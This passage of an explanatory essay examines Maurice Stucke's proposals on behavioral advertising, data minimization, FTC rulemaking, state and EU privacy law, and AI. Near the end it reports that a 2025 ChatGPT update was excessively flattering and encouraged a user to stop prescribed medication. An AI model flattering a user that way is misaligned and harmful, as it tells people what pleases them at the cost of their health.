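Online display advertising shows how this can happen. Stucke imagines a break-up of Google's advertising business that cuts intermediaries' fees from 35 percent of what advertisers spend to 10 percent. For every $100 of advertising, publishers and advertisers would keep another $25. A court could put that figure in its opinion, but it would have no comparable figure for what readers lose when companies track them. Stucke agrees that newspapers might gain from the lower fees and spend the money on reporting, but he objects that the companies would still compete to profile readers. Judge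 Leonie Brinkema declined to order a break-up in September 2026, a decision that Vaheesan (2026) criticizes as too lenient in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*.

The other trap is to choose more competition whenever the right answer is unclear. An official who can't tell whether data sharing will harm privacy may approve it because competition usually helps consumers. Stucke would first ask what the companies are competing to do. There is a case for sharing search logs with rivals that want to give better answers, but if they want the logs to build advertising profiles, more competition could make users worse off.

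Policymakers can also make the opposite mistake. A dominant company may cite privacy as a reason to keep its data from rivals while continuing to use that data itself, and Stucke warns in ProMarket that some data-opolies already exploit this conflict between privacy and competition. There is no standard formula for weighing the two aims, and the International Competition Network (2024), a body of competition authorities, accepts that jurisdictions may weigh them differently.

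### Stucke's preferred rules

The package Stucke favors begins with data minimization. A company could collect and use personal data only where it needs the data to provide its product or service, and behavioral advertising would never count as a need. Without that exclusion, a free service could argue that it needs profiles to pay for itself.

People would also have the right to refuse profiling, personalized recommendations, and the combining of their data with data from elsewhere. Companies could not penalize them for refusing.

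Finally, companies could not use dark patterns to obtain data, and consent obtained that way would be void. Stucke's examples include a large "I consent" box next to a refusal option in small print, and a refusal that takes several clicks when acceptance takes one. In 2018 the Norwegian Consumer Council found that default settings and designs of this kind steered users of Facebook and Google toward the least private options.

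Someone would still have to decide what a service needs. Google Maps needs a driver's location to give her directions, but using it to warn other drivers about traffic helps them rather than her. A strict regulator might forbid that use, while a lenient one might let companies describe almost any collection as an improvement to the service. Stucke rules out advertising, which settles the most important case but leaves many others. He points to one, the conflict between data minimization and the large amounts of data companies use to train AI models.

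### One YouTube user

Maya, an imaginary YouTube viewer, is watching a video about marathon training. Last night she searched Google for the causes of knee pain, and this morning she read several news sites that carry Google's trackers.

Under a typical state opt-out law, she can stop Google from choosing her ads based on the news sites, but Google can still use the videos she has watched and most of her searches. Under Stucke's rules, YouTube could show her an ad for running shoes because the video is about running, but it could not use last night's search to show her an ad for a knee brace. If she turned off personalized recommendations, she could still find videos by searching or through the channels she follows. YouTube could not lower her picture quality in response, or hide the button for refusing.

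"Without penalty" would need a careful definition. California already lets a company charge different prices if the difference reasonably reflects the value of a customer's data. If YouTube could charge viewers like Maya what their profiles would have earned it, some could not afford privacy. But if it had to serve everyone on the same terms, viewers who accepted profiling would help pay for those who refused.

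### Opt-in or ban

Stucke has argued for a ban on behavioral advertising or, at least, a rule that companies must get people's consent first. The two rules would affect Maya differently only if she would consent to the advertising.

| Rule | If Maya makes no choice | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| State opt-out law | YouTube may show her behavioral ads | She can refuse ads based on other companies' sites, but not most ads based on Google's own data |
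| Opt-in rule | YouTube may not show her behavioral ads | She can agree to them |
| Ban | YouTube may not show her behavioral ads | Nothing |

Stucke's own case against data ownership also counts against an opt-in rule. If people cannot judge what they lose by giving up their data, clicking "yes" does not mean they have understood the bargain. Unlike under a ban, companies would still earn more from users who agreed, so they would compete to win consent, and regulators would have to keep looking for new dark patterns.

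A ban would also deny personalized ads to people who want them. In a 2021 survey, 81 percent of respondents preferred to keep their data private even if their ads became less relevant. The survey was for Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against this kind of advertising, so the true share may be lower. Even if the figure is accurate, a large minority might accept less privacy in exchange for more relevant ads. An opt-in rule respects their choice. Connecticut enacted a narrower version in 2024, which requires companies to get opt-in consent before showing targeted ads to anyone under 18.

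### Paying for free services

A comment published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that limits on data collection, including opt-in rules, would shrink the market for online services that depend on advertising, especially news. This objection is serious because people who gained privacy could lose services they value.

Meta's recent growth shows that a very large company can prosper with less data from outside its own services. Its worldwide advertising revenue reached $41.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, about three and a half times the figure for the same quarter of 2018, even though most iPhone users had refused tracking across apps. But Meta could still profile people from what they did on Facebook and Instagram, and managing without those profiles would be much harder.

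The closest recent evidence on publishers is the 30 percent fall in revenue per impression in the 2024 Privacy Sandbox tests. Neither that figure nor the earlier estimate of 70 percent measures the effect of a ban that applied to everyone.

Even a 30 percent loss of revenue could hurt. In the first half of 2022, Meta made about $14 billion in profit on $56.7 billion in revenue. A 30 percent drop would have reduced its revenue by about $17 billion, eliminating that profit unless Meta also cut its costs. Meta could probably make such cuts, but a struggling newspaper might have little left to cut.

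The present system has not protected newspapers either. Stucke reports that advertising revenue at US newspapers fell from $49 billion in 2006 to $9.7 billion in 2022, while behavioral advertising grew. He blames Google and Facebook for much of this, although newspapers also lost classified advertising to specialist websites. A ban could bring some money back to newspapers. At present an advertiser can identify a newspaper's readers and reach them later on a cheaper site. Without profiles, the advertiser would have to buy space next to the articles they read.

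Google might also gain from a ban on behavioral advertising. Search ads work without profiles, so some of the money now spent on behavioral ads would probably move to search, where Google is already dominant. A ban would therefore weaken Meta's business more than Google's, and the antitrust case over search would still be needed.

### Addiction without profiles

Stucke concedes that services funded by contextual ads could still be addictive, but he is reluctant to regulate every technique for holding attention, because books, films and operas are meant to hold it too. He relies instead on the right to refuse profiling and personalized recommendations.

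That answer depends on people exercising the right. Stucke's 2025 proposals would require opt-in consent for behavioral advertising but only let people opt out of profiling. His criticism of the state laws applies here too, since most people will keep the default and the profiling will continue. A compulsive gambler may be the least likely to turn off the recommendations that keep him betting. Requiring opt-in consent for profiling as well would protect him better, though he could still consent.

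## How the book was received and what became of its proposals

In *Breaking Away*, Stucke did not settle what kind of law governments should use to adopt his rules. He has since proposed first using an old power of the FTC and later strengthening state privacy laws.

### Reviews

Few scholars seem to have reviewed the book. The fullest review, by Kirk of Queen's University Belfast in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, is largely favorable. Much of the writing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal repeated how serious privacy violations are for society. Kirk thinks Stucke does something more useful by using economics and competition law to explain why the market produces them. Kirk mainly praises Stucke's attempt to stop policymakers from treating regulation as a trade-off between competition and privacy. This praise is a little generous, since Stucke spends a whole chapter on cases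 where the two conflict.

Kirk also has reservations about the book's remedies, which range from closer monitoring by antitrust authorities to data-sharing duties, consent rules and a ban on surveillance. Stucke leaves open what type of law should impose them and how strict it should be, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still support anything from official guidance to a ban. Kirk agrees with Stucke that no country can solve the problem alone, but points out that the remedies need strong enforcement, which international law rarely provides. This second reservation seems less damaging, because a government can regulate companies that do business in its territory without waiting for a treaty, as the European Union has done with Meta.

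### A handbook for competition authorities

The International Competition Network's *Competition law enforcement at the intersection between competition and privacy* (2024) is a non-binding handbook for officials whose cases involve both subjects. It describes four ways privacy and competition policy can relate to each other. The network began the project in 2020, two years before Stucke's book came out.

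| Relationship | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | A landlord hides a listening device in a couple's apartment | Leave the case to privacy law |
| They support each other | Google's terms for phone makers hold back search engines that offer more privacy | Use antitrust law |
| The market fails | Companies earn more by weakening privacy than by protecting it | Use privacy and consumer law to change what companies gain |
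| They conflict | A rival needs a monopoly's customer data in order to compete | Limit what the monopoly shares, and decide who must give consent |

The market-failure category is closest to Stucke's argument. When people want privacy and companies do not supply it, the network advises officials to ask whether the cause is a lack of competition or the way the companies make money. If a dating app started selling its users' data after buying its last serious rival, market power is a likely cause, but if a dozen small dating apps all sell their users' data, another rival will probably not help. The network suggests checking whether privacy improved or worsened when new companies entered the market. Nobody collected such evidence when TikTok arrived.

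A French gas case illustrates the fourth category. GDF Suez had been the monopoly supplier, and years after the market opened, its new rivals each held only between 5 and 13 percent. One of them complained in 2014 that GDF Suez was using its old customer records to win business. The competition authority ordered it to share customers' names, addresses and consumption unless they objected. GDF Suez would have preferred to share only the data of customers who agreed, because many people never respond. A default that protects privacy can therefore also protect a monopoly, which complicates Stucke's case for making privacy the default.

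The handbook is less helpful with hard cases. The network wants a legal standard that leaves officials little room for subjective judgment but does not supply one.

Five of the handbook's footnotes cite *Breaking Away*, on subjects such as emotional marketing and the risk that someone will identify people in anonymized data. These citations do not show that the book changed any authority's position. The handbook names no individual authors, and in his 2025 paper Stucke credits it to the network's member agencies, including the FTC.

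The handbook does more than cite Stucke. Its footnote about YouTube's channel owners is almost word for word the same as one in his 2023 article. The drafters may have worked from his writing, or he may have helped them, but the documents do not show which. Either way, the handbook is weak independent support for his argument, although he relies on its market-failure category in the 2025 paper.

### The plan for the Federal Trade Commission

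The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition" as well as unfair or deceptive practices. In his 2023 article, Stucke urged the FTC to use the ban on unfair methods against abuses of personal data, including behavioral advertising. In 2021, the campaign group Accountable Tech had petitioned the agency to ban such advertising.

Stucke prefers this route because Congress attached more conditions to rules against unfair practices. To make those rules, the FTC must follow extra procedures and prove that the practice causes substantial injury to consumers. It does not have to prove such injury for a rule against an unfair method of competition, and Stucke argues that it can make one through the ordinary process of publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version.

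The ban on unfair methods also suits Stucke's account of a race to the bottom. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1922, a manufacturer had labeled underwear as wool when it contained little. This hurt customers and also honest manufacturers, who had to mislabel their own goods or lose sales. Stucke thinks behavioral advertising puts publishers in the same position.

The comparison has a weakness, because a false label deceives buyers, but a publisher can openly tell readers that it tracks them. Stucke admitted that limits on behavioral advertising may not fit neatly into any existing category of unfair methods, which would make a court challenge more likely to succeed. He did not expect the FTC to solve the whole problem and still wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law.

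### Objections to the plan

Opponents could argue that the FTC has no power to make such a rule. It has usually dealt with unfair methods of competition through individual cases. They could also argue that Congress would have had little reason to make one kind of rule harder to issue if the agency could avoid the extra requirements by relabeling the rule.

Stucke replies that the act lets the FTC make rules to carry out its ban. In 1973 a federal appeals court used that provision to uphold a rule requiring octane ratings on gasoline pumps. When Congress later added the extra procedures for unfair practices, it said they would not affect "any authority" over unfair methods of competition. But those words preserve whatever power the FTC already had without confirming that it had any. His reply therefore depends heavily on the 1973 decision, which courts elsewhere in the country do not have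 to follow.

Another objection comes from the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. US spending on digital advertising exceeded $200 billion in 2021, and Congress had debated privacy bills without passing one.

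Stucke answers that the environmental agency in that case had found a new power in a minor provision, while stopping unfair methods of competition has been a central task of the FTC since 1914. Congress deliberately left the term open. A Senate committee reasoned at the time that if the law listed twenty unfair practices, businesses could invent others. This is good evidence that Congress wanted the FTC to have broad power. But judges who apply the doctrine are suspicious of agencies that use broad old language to regulate a large part of the economy, so the breadth of the power may weaken his argument.

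Companies could also argue that a ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. An appeals court had earlier rejected a federal rule requiring telephone companies to get customers' permission before using their records, partly because the regulator had not properly considered an opt-out.

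Stucke replies that tracking people is not speech. He imagines an army of salespeople who follow someone all day, read what she reads and listen to her conversations until they find the right moment for an emotional pitch. The pitch might be speech, but he does not think the stalking is. He also argues that even if a court treated tracking as commercial speech, the government could still restrict it to protect privacy. In 2020 most Supreme Court justices accepted a general ban on automated calls to cell phones, even though its challengers wanted to make political calls.

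Stucke also argues that data minimization differs from the Vermont law, which let insurers, researchers and journalists use the prescription records but kept them from marketers. Data minimization would limit every unnecessary use of data. This argument supports his full package better than a ban on behavioral advertising alone, which would single out marketing much as Vermont did. The broader rule may therefore be safer in court, even though it would affect more businesses. Stucke accepts that an opt-in rule would be more likely than a ban to survive a court challenge, but he thinks fear of the courts is a poor reason to choose it.

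### What happened to the plan

The FTC tried out the rulemaking power on a different subject in April 2024, when it issued a rule banning most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival company, as an unfair method of competition. A federal judge in Pennsylvania sided with the FTC. But that August, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside, holding that the agency has no power to make substantive rules of this kind. A judge in Florida accepted that the power exists but found that the major questions doctrine probably barred this use of it.

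The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement. The 1973 decision still stands, but opponents of a new privacy rule could sue in Texas. They would also benefit from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Stucke's plan relied on the FTC's freedom to decide what counts as unfair. Congress can still give an agency that freedom, but judges now decide its limits for themselves.

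A later ruling on free speech was more helpful to Stucke. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that keeping Americans' data from China was an important aim unrelated to the content of speech. But they stressed that their decision was narrow, and an American company's advertising business does not raise similar national security concerns.

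The FTC also considered a privacy rule. In August 2022 it opened an inquiry into "commercial surveillance", relying mainly on its power over unfair practices, and asked whether such surveillance also harmed competition. The agency had not proposed a rule by the time the Biden administration ended in January 2025. It had only updated its children's privacy rules, requiring separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with others for targeted advertising.

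The FTC can still bring cases against individual companies, but an order against one publisher would not stop the others from profiling their readers. A case against Google or Meta would affect far more people, but it could take years.

### Congress

Stucke expected critics to say that Congress should make such an important decision. He answered that Congress is too slow for markets in which one or two companies can quickly become dominant. Google and Apple accounted for 39 percent of sales of mobile operating systems in 2010, and by 2018 they had the whole market. He also doubted that public support would be enough, because California passed its 2018 privacy law under the threat of a ballot initiative, and there are no federal ballot initiatives. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to defeat a major antitrust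 bill.

Stucke's doubts about Congress have proved justified. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. In 2024 the leaders of the two responsible committees, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The House committee canceled its meeting on the bill that June. Lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether people should be able to sue companies themselves. In February 2025 House Republicans set up a working group to start again, and that June Stucke still described the United States as lacking a comprehensive federal privacy law.

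But the FTC was no faster. More than two years after opening its inquiry, it had not even proposed a general rule. Stucke was right that waiting for Congress leaves people unprotected, but he underestimated how slow an agency can be when it expects a court challenge.

His 2025 paper discusses the states, which do not need to rely on the 1914 act. He points out that many states are suing the data-opolies over privacy while their own privacy laws help the same companies stay dominant. State laws still have to survive First Amendment challenges, and a future federal law could override them.

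### Europe and Meta's "pay or consent"

The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from its different services. It also needs consent to use, for advertising, data from the sites and apps of other companies that use its services. Google would need Maya's permission to use last night's search to choose her ads on YouTube. This closes part of the first-party loophole that American state laws leave open. But the article does not stop YouTube from using her YouTube history to choose ads on YouTube, because the GDPR governs that use.

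In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram or to pay for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. Meta relied on a ruling that July by the EU's highest court, which allowed "an appropriate fee" where one was necessary. But as the International Competition Network notes, the court also held that a company's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely.

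In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's offer had broken Article 5(2), because users who refused could not get an equivalent service that used less of their data. It fined Meta €200 million. That was about half a day of the company's advertising revenue in early 2025, so the fine alone gave it little reason to change.

The pressure to redesign the service had more effect. Meta cut its prices in November 2024 and added a free version with less personalized ads. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a new choice, starting in January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for less personalized ads.

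This comes closer than anything in American law to Stucke's idea that people should be able to refuse without a penalty. It is still far from a ban, and its effect will depend on how many people choose the more private version and how Meta presents the choice.

### Artificial intelligence

Stucke has since applied his argument to AI. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, he and Ezrachi still worry that a few companies could come to dominate the industry. But Stucke thinks more competition between AI companies could also do harm if they make their money from behavioral advertising.

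In his article on AI for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Stucke reports that Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8 percent and on Instagram by 6 percent. Advertisers who used the tools got 7 percent more conversions (sales or other responses they wanted). These figures suggest that AI makes Meta's existing business more profitable, but they do not show that competition between AI companies caused the change or that users were worse off.

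Stucke also expects ads that respond to a viewer's mood. His 2025 paper describes researchers who trained a model on videos of people's faces as they watched advertisements. The model learned to recognize emotions, which the researchers compared with whether the viewers said they were interested. Its accuracy was around 90 percent. Recognizing interest is easier than changing what people buy, and most people do not let advertisers film them.

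Another of his examples fits the argument less well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and Stucke describes how it encouraged one user to stop taking prescribed medication. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, which suggests that a company can build a harmful product without selling behavioral ads, and that his limits on such ads would not have prevented this episode.

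In October 2025, a few months after his paper appeared, Meta provided a better example by announcing that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize their ads from that December. It initially excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.
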